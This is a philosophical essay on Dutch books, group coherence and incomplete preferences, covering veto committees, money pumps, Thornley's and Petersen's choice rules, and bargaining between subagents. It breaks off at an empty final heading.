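A bookmaker can often exploit groups that break the rule, even if the members end up agreeing. The philosopher David Christensen had already described a couple of this kind. Suppose the husband thinks there is an even chance that his wife will put the chance of rain at 40% or less after she reads the forecast. He considers her too cheerful about the weather, so he would still say 70% if she did. The bookmaker makes two sales to the husband and may then buy a bet from the wife:

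1. For $7, the husband buys a bet that pays $10 if it rains. The bookmaker will refund the price and cancel the bet if the wife's figure turns out to be above 40%.
2. For $1.50, the husband buys a bet that pays $3 if the wife's figure is 40% or less.
3. If her figure is 40% or less, the bookmaker buys a $10 bet on rain from her for $4.

If the wife's figure is above 40%, the bookmaker refunds the $7 and keeps $1.50. Otherwise, he takes in $8.50 and pays out $7, and the two bets on rain cancel out, so he again keeps $1.50. The couple therefore loses $1.50 from their joint account even if the wife reads the forecast and says 70%.

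Alice's defence doesn't help this couple, because the wife is the only possible seller and cannot leave the selling to someone else. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the Dutch book against Group-Reflection works when only one member could turn out willing to sell, but is doubtful when several might.

Bovens and Rabinowicz don't conclude that groups should obey the principle, since it would make people defer to members who reason badly or know less than they do. Their restricted version requires you to defer to a member only if you believe that she started from the same probabilities as you, is rational, and has all your evidence and everyone else's. None of the three women meets this condition, because none can see her own hat. The husband doesn't have to defer to his wife either, because he distrusts her judgment. The couple therefore breaks no rule that Bovens and Rabinowicz accept about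 when to defer, yet the bookmaker still profits from their lack of trust.

Something similar can happen to one person over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes another of Christensen's examples, a man who has just taken a drug that in an hour will make him believe he can fly. He would be foolish to adopt that opinion now, but a bookmaker who knows about the drug can still profit from the difference between his present and future opinions. His present and future selves are in much the same position as the husband and wife, and they share the same money.

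### One inconsistent mind or two consistent ones?

Some philosophers think that a group whose members disagree is irrational in the same sense as an inconsistent person. Pettigrew sets out the argument in *Should we agree?* (2022). A rational person must give the same probability to two claims that logic guarantees are both true or both false. Suppose someone gives 70% to "it will rain on Saturday" and 40% to "it is false that Saturday will be dry". The bookmaker can sell her a bet on the first claim for $6.50 and buy a bet on the second from her for $4.50, the same trades he made with the couple. If her sure loss shows that she is irrational, it seems that the couple's sure loss should show that they are too.

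Pettigrew calls the resulting rule Consensus. A group satisfies it if one consistent set of probabilities could include every member's opinions. A group can fail it even when its members have opinions about different claims. Suppose one person gives 60% to rain tomorrow and another gives 80% to both rain and wind tomorrow. A bookmaker can sell the second person a $10 bet on rain and wind for $7.90 and buy a $10 bet on rain from the first for $6.10. He keeps at least $1.80, because he collects on the bet he bought whenever he has to pay on the one he sold.

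An obvious reply to the comparison with one person is that a man loses nothing when only his neighbour loses money. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin will land heads and Bob is certain that it will land tails. A bookmaker can sell each of them, for $99, a bet that pays $100 if they are right, and keep $98 after paying the winner. Cara makes a sensible $5 bet with the same bookmaker at even odds and wins. The three have together lost $93, and they were bound to lose at least that much, but this is no reason to think that Cara did anything wrong, since anyone who ever bets belongs to some group like this one.

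Pettigrew objects to the sure-loss argument for a different reason, which is that it considers only one series of bets. Opinions that do badly against a clever bookmaker might do well enough elsewhere to make up for it. He prefers to score opinions by how well they would guide all the decisions their owner might face, weighted by how likely each decision is. Under certain assumptions about those weights, the scores are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that anyone who holds a probability expects it to score better than any alternative. If a group breaks Consensus, its members could then hold other opinions that satisfy it and give the group a better total score, whatever happens.

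A simple member of this family penalises each opinion by the square of its distance from the truth, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If it rains, the husband's penalty for saying 70% is 0.09 and the wife's for saying 40% is 0.36, for a total of 0.45. If both had said 55%, the total would have been 0.405. If it stays dry, the total is 0.65 with their original opinions and 0.605 if both say 55%. So their total penalty is lower if they agree on 55%, whether or not it rains.

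But only the total is sure to improve. If it rains, the husband's own penalty rises from 0.09 to about 0.2, and his wife gets the benefit. This argument answers Pettigrew's objection but not the one about the neighbour, because a person who doesn't care about the total has no reason to accept it.

Pettigrew accepts a limit of this kind. He thinks a group can be irrational only if it has an end and fails to use the best available means to it, so his arguments apply only to groups whose end is to maximise their members' total score. He compares this with Donald Gillies's requirement that the members share a purpose and can communicate. Sworn enemies do not share a purpose, and a random selection of people from around the world may not either. Even a shared purpose may not be enough, because pursuing it might not maximise the members' total welfare. For example, a group might form to protect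 wildlife in an area although a few members have relatives there whose farms would suffer.

He also shows that a group whose members cannot communicate may do best by disagreeing. Suppose Ada will see the result of one coin toss and Baz the result of another, and they cannot talk afterwards. They could make sure they agree by ignoring what they see, but then both would stay at 50% for each coin. However the coins land, they do better if they start with the same probabilities and each learns from their own coin. Ada then becomes certain of the first result and Baz of the second. Good advice for the whole group can therefore produce parts that disagree, and a bookmaker who could reach both Ada and Baz would find different prices for the same bet.

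### When a group's loss matters

The bookmaker makes the same $2 from two strangers as from a couple with a joint account, so the existence of a Dutch book reveals little about whether anything will change. For a loss to push a group towards coherence, or towards any other change, four things seem necessary:

- The parts share a purse, so that a loss on one part's trade falls on all of them.
- Each part can trade on the purse without the others.
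- Someone who wants to exploit the difference between the parts can find them and trade with them.
- Some person or process suffers the loss and can change the arrangement.

Two strangers fail the first condition. One wins and the other loses, and neither has any reason to care about their combined total. They might still want to bet directly with each other to save the $2 the bookmaker takes, but that gives them no reason to agree about the weather.

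The third condition matters because a Dutch book is only a possible loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker, and that the same inconsistency could earn them a sure gain if somebody offered the bets the other way round. For example, a careless trader who sold the wife a $10 bet on rain for $3.90 and bought one from the husband for $7.10 would give the couple $3.20 whether or not it rained. The danger is greatest for someone who has to state odds and let an opponent who is trying to win choose which side to take.

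A firm whose trading desks quote prices all day is close to that position. Suppose one desk buys a contract that pays out if fuel prices rise, and another desk sells the same contract to the same bank for $200,000 less. The firm has lost $200,000 whatever happens to fuel prices. It meets the first three conditions, but the fourth is doubtful. If the firm judges each desk by its own results, one of the two will look successful whichever way prices move, and neither has much reason to report the problem. The owners bear the loss but may never see it, because it doesn't appear in any single desk's accounts. An office that compared all the contracts could find the loss and cancel the two trades.

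The owners may not want such an office. Pettigrew notes that a group has reason to set up lines of communication only if the gain from agreeing exceeds the cost. If the office costs $300,000 a year and the desks make this mistake once a year, the owners are better off leaving things as they are. The pressure on a firm to eliminate a sure loss depends on the size of the loss. Competitors may drive out a firm that loses a great deal this way, but a small loss may last indefinitely.

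The couple with the joint account can meet all four conditions if a bookmaker finds them and they read their bank statements, but they can stop the loss in several ways. They could agree on one probability and both bet on it, which would make the couple coherent, at least about the weather. They could open separate accounts, and then the bookmaker would still make his $2 but no shared fund would lose it. Or they could require both signatures for every bet, so that the husband would block his wife's sale at $4.50 and she would block his purchase at $6.50. The couple would then neither buy nor sell the bet at any price between $4 and $7, even though neither of them had changed their mind about the rain.

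## Can parts that each hold a veto escape exploitation without a shared utility function?

If a couple disagree about the chance of rain but require both signatures on every bet, a bookmaker can't exploit their disagreement, and neither has to change their mind. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that, more generally, a system whose parts must all consent to a trade never wastes resources by going in circles, even though no single utility function describes its choices. If he is right, a system under pressure to avoid exploitation could still remain incoherent as a whole indefinitely.

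### Pizza by unanimous consent

In Wentworth's example, a committee of two decides what goes on a shared pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Each member's score is 1 if the pizza has their topping and 0 if it doesn't. The committee accepts a trade only if it raises at least one score and lowers neither.

The committee will trade plain cheese for pepperoni, mushroom or both, and will trade either single topping for both. But it won't swap pepperoni for mushroom, because the first member vetoes that, or mushroom for pepperoni, because the second member does.

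A trader cannot get this committee to accept a series of trades that ends where it began, because each trade it accepts raises at least one member's score and lowers nobody's. The same is true of any group that needs unanimity for every change.

The committee also has a preferential gap, meaning that it can lack a preference between two options even after one of them is slightly improved. Suppose the pepperoni pizza comes with a free drink that each member values at 0.1. Both prefer pepperoni with the drink to pepperoni without it. The mushroom lover would still veto trading a mushroom pizza for pepperoni with the drink, because her score would fall from 1 to 0.1, and the pepperoni lover would veto the reverse trade. The committee also won't swap mushroom and plain pepperoni in either direction. A single utility function for the committee would therefore have to give mushroom the same utility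 as pepperoni, both with and without the drink. The drink would then add no utility, even though both members prefer having it.

The argument needs the drink because, with only the four original pizzas, a function could give pepperoni and mushroom equal utility and describe the committee fairly well. Wentworth and David Lorell give the exact condition in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). No utility function represents the system's preferences when it prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. If no such trio exists, the system can be treated as indifferent wherever it has no preference.

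One could still number the pizzas so that whenever the committee prefers one pizza to another, the preferred one gets the higher number. From lowest to highest, the order could be cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both toppings, or the same list with pepperoni and mushroom swapped. Wentworth objects that this treats the missing preference as something an observer hasn't found out yet. The committee has no hidden preference between pepperoni and mushroom, and it keeps whichever it has.

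So the order of the offers matters. A committee that starts with cheese and meets the pepperoni offer first will keep pepperoni when someone later offers mushroom. Whoever arranges the offers can choose between the two outcomes, as the agenda setter could with majority votes, but cannot lead this committee to anything a member likes less than its starting option.

### How many members does it take?

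Wentworth also argued for the converse. Any preferences without cycles, over finitely many options, match those of some committee that requires unanimity.

A system with incomplete preferences can be treated as a committee with one member for each complete ranking of the options that agrees with those preferences. If the system prefers A to B, every ranking puts A above B, so no member vetoes trading B for A. If it has no preference between them, at least one ranking puts A higher and at least one puts B higher, so a member vetoes the trade in each direction. For the four pizzas, there are only two such rankings, so the committee has two members.

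Usually far fewer members are needed than there are rankings. The smallest number that works is the order dimension of the preferences. A coherent agent's preferences have order dimension 1, because one ranking captures them all, and the preferences over the four pizzas have order dimension 2.

Adding olives raises the number of members needed to three. Suppose there are eight pizzas, one for each combination of toppings, every added topping is an improvement, and the system has no other preferences. Some member must rank pepperoni alone above mushroom with olives, or nobody would veto swapping the first for the second. Likewise, some member must rank mushroom alone above pepperoni with olives, and some member must rank olives alone above pepperoni with mushroom. With only two members, one would have to hold two of these three rankings, say the first two. That member would rank pepperoni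 above mushroom with olives, mushroom with olives at least as high as mushroom, mushroom above pepperoni with olives, and pepperoni with olives at least as high as pepperoni. The member would then rank pepperoni above itself, which is impossible, so two members are not enough. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

This converse is a representation theorem, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It shows that an observer can describe the system as a committee, not that the system has parts. Someone might have the same gaps in their preferences because they lack information or haven't had time to think. Wentworth went further and hypothesised that human behaviour approximates the choices of many negotiating parts.

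The theorem also depends on how Wentworth defines preference. He takes "no preference" to mean that an agent keeps its current option, so the theorem doesn't fit an agent that picks at random when it has no preference. He counts one option as preferred to another whenever a chain of preferences connects them, which makes the preferences transitive. The theorem leaves out chance, and he called it "a wide-open problem" whether a similar committee could represent a system that faces uncertain outcomes.

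### Two markets with the same price

Wentworth thinks gaps in preferences matter mainly because they explain systems whose preferences depend on their history. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences look inconsistent if we record only the current city, but not if we count "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller cannot move between these two states, and so has no preference between them.

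In a market, the hidden part of the state is who owns what. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, worked through an example in a 2023 dialogue based on his arguments with Wentworth. Alice cares more about peppers and Bob cares more about mushrooms. With p peppers and m mushrooms, Alice's utility is log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) and Bob's is log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m). So Alice prefers the bundle with the higher p × p × m, and Bob prefers the one with the higher p × m × m.

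Suppose three peppers trade for one mushroom. Alice is content at that price when she has six times as many peppers as mushrooms, and Bob when he has one and a half times as many. Soares accidentally gives each of them the other's ratio. With the ratios corrected, both would refuse the deal in his example, which is 25,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms. His point survives if the outsider offers 60,000 peppers instead:

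| Who owns nearly everything | Holdings before | Holdings after | Owner's score before | Owner's score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 120,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 180,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 288,000 | 324,000 |
| Bob | 30,000 peppers, 20,000 mushrooms | 90,000 peppers, 10,000 mushrooms | 12,000 | 9,000 |

The scores count peppers and mushrooms in thousands. The other trader has too few vegetables to make a difference. Alice's market accepts the offer and Bob's refuses it, although the two markets have the same price.

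Soares replied that this is a problem with the description. A market may well value "Alice gains 60,000 peppers" differently from "Bob gains 60,000 peppers", so its preferences should range over lists of who owns what. Wentworth answered with two more offers. In the first, Alice loses a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms, and in the second, Alice gains three peppers and Bob loses two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have been two peppers better off and Bob no worse off. So even when its preferences cover who owns what, the market can miss a gain, though nobody can pump money out of it.

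Soares thought that competent traders would accept both offers and split the proceeds, which is a bargain of the sort that removes the vetoes.

### Refusing a loss and missing a gain

The trader who swapped an apple for an orange and back again was using the simplest pump against preferential gaps, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. In a version with pizzas, the agent starts with a pepperoni pizza (A). The trader offers a mushroom pizza (B) for A, and then a pepperoni pizza with a slice missing (A−) for B. The agent has no preference between B and either pepperoni pizza.

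The veto committee is safe from this, because the pepperoni lover refuses to part with A. But if the trader offers B for A and then A+, a pepperoni pizza with a free drink, for B, the committee refuses the first trade and keeps A. It hasn't lost anything, but it has followed a dominated strategy, because both members would rather have A+, which they could have had by making both trades.

Thornley used this case to argue that the fault lies in how the committee decides, not in the gap. His policy is never to take anything worse than an option one has already refused. An agent that follows it and gives up A for B will then refuse A−, so Chang's pump fails. Gustafsson's longer Precaution pump also fails. An agent that has refused the plain orange will not take the orange minus a penny, so it can refuse every offer and keep its apple without risk, and it has no reason to pay the first penny.

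Thornley argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent turns down X only if something still to come is no worse than X, so the policy always leaves it at least one option. If the policy rules out Z because Z is worse than X, it also rules out anything worse than Z, since that is worse than X too. The agent therefore never has to pass up Z for something it likes less.

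To deal with the generous trader, Thornley adds a forward-looking rule he calls Caprice. The agent discards any sequence of trades if another available sequence does at least as well by every one of its utility functions and better by at least one. It then picks freely among the rest. Starting from A, it discards the plan of keeping A because it could end up with A+, so it may finish with either A+ or B.

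A single mind with gaps can do this, but it is harder for a committee. The pepperoni lover would agree to swap A for B only if he expected the committee to go on to A+. But once the committee holds B, the mushroom lover prefers to keep it and vetoes the swap to A+. The pepperoni lover foresees this and refuses the first swap. So foresight doesn't get the committee to A+ unless the mushroom lover can commit in advance to allowing the second swap.

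### Petersen's theorems

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's idea into a set of theorems and distinguished two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it. The veto committee is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

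Petersen requires preferences to be Suzumura consistent, but not necessarily complete or even transitive. Suzumura consistency means that if a series of options leads from A to B, and the agent likes each at least as much as the one before, it does not strictly prefer A to B. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, showed that a choice rule he calls Strong Maximality always leaves an agent something to choose if and only if its preferences meet this condition. Under that rule, the agent strikes out every option that is worse than another, and then every option it finds just as good as one it has struck out. Suppose it likes C more than B, is indifferent between A and B, and cannot compare A with C. It strikes out B and then A, and chooses C.

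Petersen adds a condition to Bradley's rule. A plan that survives the rule is acceptable now if no other surviving plan was better at an earlier point. In Chang's pump, an agent holding B has no preference between keeping it and trading it for A−. But when the agent still held A, ending with B was acceptable and ending with A− was not, so the added condition rules out A−.

He proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic. If it knows what choices it will face, it ends up only with outcomes that were acceptable from the start. If it faces known risks and makes the best plan it can at each point, the result still holds as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards from the end doesn't need that condition. In all these cases the number of plans is finite, and the agent's ranking of plans doesn't change merely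 because it has carried out the first steps.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes this result to imply that rational agents need not maximise expected utility. That seems right for the part of the argument that rests on money pumps for Completeness, but the implications for composite systems are less clear. Petersen has pointed out that his theorems concern a single agent with gaps in its preferences, not a group whose members disagree, and he thinks collusion between the members would be a major difficulty in building such an agent out of parts.

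### Unforeseen offers

In the discussion under *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth objected that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will meet. A committee offered a mushroom pizza can't tell whether anyone will later offer pepperoni and a drink. He suspects that rules like Caprice work because small decision trees are a poor model of the world.

Thornley replied that the agent only needs probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that holding B will lead to an offer of A+, and the agent would accept that offer with probability q. Choosing B is then a lottery with a 0.5q chance of A+ and otherwise B. The agent compares this lottery with A. Neither choice is dominated, whether or not the agent prefers one. If it has no idea that an offer might come, it may well miss out on A+, but it won't know that it has, so the mistake gives it no reason to change its preferences.

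Petersen similarly argues that an agent with complete preferences will make the same mistakes if it overlooks an option. He allows that new options can surprise an agent, but he has not worked out the case in which surprises and known risks occur together.

These replies seem good when judged by the agent's own reasons, but they are weaker as answers to an outsider who can see the missed gains, such as a designer or a competitor.

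### Does remembering refusals fill in the gaps?

An agent that follows Thornley's policy must remember what it has turned down, and this has two costs.

Avoiding exploitation without a shared utility function can make decisions harder to compute. Dynamic programming, a standard way to solve long decision problems, starts at the end and stores only the best continuation from each point. This works because the best continuation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Jaffray (2013) points out in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* that an agent whose choices depend on more than what lies ahead can't use this method. He proposes substitutes, based on cooperation between the decision maker's successive selves, that prevent money pumps and remain practical to compute. Coherent choices can be hard to compute too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara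 that, for a large class of utility functions, agents cannot feasibly compute choices that satisfy the rationality axioms and must settle for approximations.

Wentworth raised the other drawback. Suppose an agent turns down a whole pepperoni pizza in favour of mushroom. From then on, it will never swap the mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza with a slice missing, though it had no preference between these two before. Each refusal seems to add a preference, so the agent might still become coherent in the end, but more slowly. Thornley accepts that the agent's preferences move towards completeness, but thinks they would be complete only after it had met a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen.

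Petersen calls the worry "trammelling" and proves limits on it. No trammelling occurs if the agent discovers that it has more choices ahead but no new outcomes. If it discovers new outcomes, a limit still applies when the options fall into classes, with the agent able to compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes. For example, pepperoni pizzas of different sizes could be one class and mushroom pizzas of different sizes another. The agent may learn to refuse small pizzas of either kind, but it will never be bound to choose the largest pepperoni pizza over the largest mushroom one, or the reverse. This result assumes transitive preferences and doesn't cover chance events.

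For choices the agent foresees, Petersen relies on an argument instead of a proof. He imagines a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay. Wentworth replied that he cares about what the agent does after it picks a plan, and that from then on it acts as though its preferences were complete. On his view, Petersen has only moved the trammelling to the first moment.

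Petersen and Wentworth seem to be answering different questions. Petersen is right that nobody can infer a fixed ranking from one choice, since the mule might choose the water tomorrow. Wentworth is also right that an observer who sees the agent carry out a single long plan may be unable to tell it from a utility maximiser. Neither point implies that the agent can be money-pumped. The disagreement matters more for people such as Thornley who hope to use preference gaps to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

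### Which kind of safety pays?

Wentworth's case for the committee depends on what selection rewards. In 2019 he wrote that evolution and market competition select against systems that waste resources, but usually not against systems whose preferences depend on their history. Soares agreed that many existing systems are worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but he expected very capable AI systems not to pass up free resources.

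Wentworth's claim holds only where the system's history puts it at no disadvantage. A firm that misses $1 million in gains each year falls as far behind its competitors as one that loses $1 million a year to a trader. Where rivals compete on total resources, selection should favor collecting gains as well as avoiding losses.

The two pressures are unlikely to be equally strong, however. A trader who finds a way to pump money out of a system profits and will come back. When a committee merely fails to reach A+, often nobody is looking for the mistake. I therefore expect selection to remove money pumps sooner and more reliably than missed gains, which may last a long time if they are small or if rivals miss them too.

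Selection for gains need not favour a complete ranking even then. Thornley considers a designer who must fix the choices of an agent that cannot look ahead and faces one of two equally likely situations. In the first, choosing B would later lead to an offer of A+, so choosing A is a mistake. In the second, choosing A would later lead to an offer of B+, so choosing B is a mistake. If the agent chooses A with probability p, it makes a mistake with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. The designer therefore can't make mistakes less likely by giving the agent a firm preference.

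If the first situation has a 60% probability, always choosing B lowers the chance of a mistake to 40%. An agent that can foresee which situation it will face and follows Caprice never makes the mistake, and it keeps its gap. So selection may do more to reward foresight than to complete an agent's preferences, at least when foresight is easy. Parts with vetoes need more than foresight, because the pepperoni lover will not give up A based on a forecast that the mushroom lover has an incentive to falsify.

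## Will the parts strike bargains that turn the whole into one utility maximiser?

The mushroom lover could win the pepperoni lover's consent by making a binding promise to allow the second swap. Wentworth's model of the veto committee left out such promises, and in 2023 he decided that this omission had led him to the wrong conclusion. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell say that Soares convinced him *Why Subagents?* was mistaken. They now claim that parts with vetoes have an incentive to make contracts with each other until the whole behaves like a single utility maximiser.

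### Giving up a veto some of the time

In their example, John and David share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. David scores mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. John scores mushroom 2, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John blocks any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Suppose the parts have a 1/4 chance of starting with mushroom and a 3/4 chance of starting with anchovy. Someone will then offer them one trade, for anchovy if they hold mushroom or for pepperoni if they hold anchovy. They can agree beforehand to give up their vetoes.

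| Agreement | Chance of mushroom | Chance of anchovy | Chance of pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Both always drop their vetoes | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John always drops his, David drops his with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

If both always drop their vetoes, David loses, because he gives up anchovy three times as often as he gets it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by letting chance decide, when the contract is signed, whether David drops his veto. If he drops it with probability 1/3, the overall chance of anchovy stays at 3/4. The only net change is that a 1/4 chance of mushroom becomes a 1/4 chance of pepperoni, and both men expect to gain 0.25.

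### Why the gaps should disappear

Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B (here, pepperoni) to A (mushroom) but has no preference between C (anchovy) and either of them. Any preferential gap makes preferences strongly incomplete.

They first argue that a strongly incomplete system can always gain by commitment. It adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more common, and raising the second makes it rarer. The system can start by setting both to 1. If that makes C too rare, as it does with anchovy in the example, the system lowers the second probability until C is as common as it was originally. If it makes C too common, the system lowers the first. C's frequency changes continuously, so some value must work, and the system then ends up with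 B in some cases where it used to end up with A.

They also argue that a system without strong incompleteness has a utility function. Its options fall into groups, with no preference between options in the same group and at least one preference between any two groups. Suppose the system prefers s, in one group, to t, in another, and that t′ is in the same group as t. It must have a preference between s and t′, since otherwise s, t and t′ would be a strongly incomplete trio. It cannot prefer t′ to s, because it would then prefer t′ to t, which is in the same group. So it prefers s to t′. Repeating this step shows that it prefers everything in the first group to everything in the second. The groups therefore form a ranking, and numbering them from the bottom gives a utility function.

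Together, these arguments imply that a system with any gaps has a reason to keep making contracts until it has a utility function. John and David need only one contract. With probability 1/3, it leaves them ranking pepperoni above anchovy above mushroom. Otherwise, they rank anchovy and pepperoni equally, both above mushroom.

This utility function only ranks a finite list of pizzas, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also covers lotteries. John would refuse to trade the draw for a guarantee that David keeps his veto, and David would refuse to trade it for a guarantee that he loses his veto. Each would refuse even if the trade came with a free drink worth 0.1 to both. An expected utility maximiser would accept at least one of these trades, because it never values a lottery above its best possible outcome. One commenter on the post suspected that the commitments that restore Completeness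 might break Independence, and Wentworth replied that he had not looked into it.

Another commenter, Jesse Richardson, pointed out that the contract can still miss gains. Suppose offers of pepperoni for anchovy are on average three times as common as offers of anchovy for mushroom, and the pair again agrees to accept the anchovy offers with probability 1 and the pepperoni offers with probability 1/3. If they hold mushroom and get one offer of each kind, they reach pepperoni only a third of the time. Otherwise they stop at anchovy, which leaves John worse off than when he started.

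Wentworth answered that the contract was never meant to be the best one, and that the argument allows for better ones. That seems right, but the better contract may not complete the ranking. If both men know that they will be offered anchovy for mushroom and then pepperoni for anchovy, John can drop his veto on the first swap and David can drop his on the second, but only when they started with mushroom. They then always get from mushroom to pepperoni, but whether they would swap anchovy for pepperoni still depends on how they got the anchovy.

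### Keeping the promise

A contract like this is worth signing only if something enforces it. If the pair starts with anchovy and David has lost the draw, he loses a point by allowing the swap and gains nothing. If they start with mushroom, John is in the same position. Only one of them ever has to give anything up, so the other cannot retaliate. Whichever man stood to lose would use his veto if he still had it, and if both foresee this, the contract is worthless. Sharing a pizza every week would help, since either man could expect the other to stop cooperating if he broke his word.

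Gustafsson makes a related objection to Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option already refused. He accepts that an agent may remember what it turned down, but says it has no reason, when it later chooses, to let this rule anything out. The objection seems stronger against parts, because David prefers to break the plan, whereas a single agent with a gap has no such preference.

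Soares thinks that intelligent parts would overcome this. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, he imagines a market that will receive one of two offers with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other, Bob gains $1,000,000 and Alice loses $1. The two cannot trade with each other. Soares expects them to agree to accept whichever offer comes, because this makes both much richer on average. He relies on logical decision theory, on which it can be rational to keep to such a strategy even when you lose a dollar by it. When Wentworth called the opposite conclusion a theorem, Soares replied that it might be a theorem about agents who use "broken decision theories".

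Wentworth replied that none of this would lead the pancreas and the thalamus to make side deals in ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Soares agreed, and added that it was no coincidence that artificial intelligence is an existential risk and pancreases are not. Wentworth and Soares disagree less than it seems, since Wentworth was describing existing systems and Soares was describing much more capable ones. A composite system could also keep its contracts without being very intelligent if its parts run on software that enforces them.

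Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge an oddity in their model, which is that John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the pizza in front of them when they trade. One possible explanation is that someone or something else does the planning. A designer could choose a short-sighted system's preferences in advance, or evolution or neural network training could shape them.

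Thornley replied that coherence arguments were meant to show that capable agents would see for themselves that they had to act like utility maximisers, not that a far-sighted designer would fill in a short-sighted agent's preference gaps. A designer who wants the gaps can leave them in. He also noted that the designer would sometimes want to bind even an agent with no gaps. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas in exchange for mushroom, a short-sighted agent should commit to accepting mushroom even in place of something it likes better. Thornley therefore thinks we learn more from the post about how commitment helps short-sighted agents than about incomplete preferences.

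This criticism works against the traditional argument, but it matters less for whether pressure makes a composite system coherent, because training could complete the system's preferences without any part of it understanding why.

### Haggling over the gain

Wentworth and Lorell accept that bargaining can break down. If John always drops his veto, both men gain from any contract in which David drops his with a probability between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6, David expects 2.875 and John is no better off than without a deal. At 2/3, John expects 2 and David is no better off. David therefore has reason to hold out for 1/6 and John for 2/3, and if both hold out too long they get nothing.

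Soares acknowledges that the parts' utility functions alone cannot settle which bargain to strike. Doubling every number in a utility function changes nothing that matters, so there is no neutral way to compare one part's gain with another's. He thinks the parts also need to know what each considers fair, and he hopes there are standard answers, such as a split that puts each part halfway between its best and worst deals.

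One commenter doubted that the parts could always reach agreement even if they wanted to, citing the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem. Under this theorem, when a buyer and a seller each know privately what the goods are worth to them, in general no set of rules can ensure that every worthwhile sale takes place without an outside subsidy. Software could in principle use contracts that reveal private information only under agreed conditions, but the commenter expected these to take a lot of resources. Another commenter added that the parts might dislike making deals, or leaving things to chance, enough to prefer keeping their gaps.

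Private information does less harm in the pizza case than the theorem might suggest. The contract that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed benefits both men no matter how strong their preferences are, as long as both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They could adopt it without knowing each other's scores, but they would need to know each other's rankings and agree on the chances of each pizza.

If the argument is right, people who can arrange such contracts should be able to earn money from them. One commenter imagined an entrepreneur approaching neighbours in the San Francisco Bay Area who keep vetoing one another's projects. She proposes that each of them give up each veto with some probability, chosen so that everyone expects to gain. Wentworth and Lorell say most economists deny that real markets have a "representative agent", a single utility maximiser whose preferences summarise the market's.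 They ask why those economists, if they are right, haven't become rich by arranging such contracts.

A commenter who had searched the economics literature was 90% sure that economists use the term for a different idea, that a market's preferences resemble a typical individual's. The search found no general result on whether markets have complete preferences, so economists may not have rejected Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion. Still, many neighbours keep blocking one another's plans, which suggests that the cost of making and enforcing such contracts often exceeds the gain.

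### Offers that change or never come

The contract also depends on which offers John and David expect. If they expect nobody to ever offer pepperoni for anchovy, John has no reason to let David have anchovy, and no contract helps them both.

A commenter raised the case of irreversible choices. John and David are dying on a desert island, and a boat that may arrive has room for only one of them. Neither will agree to the other's rescue, and the commenter thought one was more likely to kill the other than to reach a rational settlement with him. Commenters disagreed about whether this is a counterexample. Death rules out any later swap in the other direction, so completing the pair's preferences may gain them nothing. Someone suggested in reply that they could make the trade in advance. They could, for instance, draw lots, but the loser would then have to keep his promise even though he would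 probably die.

Forecasts also affect which utility function the pair ends up with. One commenter cited the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that a whole must maximise a weighted sum of its parts' scores if it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and is indifferent whenever all its parts are. In the example, David's score counts twice as much as John's, which gives mushroom 4 and the other two pizzas 7 each. If the men had put mushroom's probability at 3/4 instead of 1/4, the contract that keeps the chance of anchovy fixed would have David always drop his veto and John drop his with probability 1/3. John's score would then count twice as much as David's.

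Wentworth and Lorell recognise that forecasts can change after the contract is signed, and say the parts should probably commit to a policy that allows for this rather than to a fixed set of preferences. A commenter thought this changes what the argument shows, because the bargained ranking would be only a tool for getting better results under the original, incomplete preferences. The system would revise the ranking whenever its forecasts changed and would have no reason to protect it. If the system could influence which offers it receives, however, it might try to keep them stable, and its ranking would then stay fixed longer.

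### Planning without a contract

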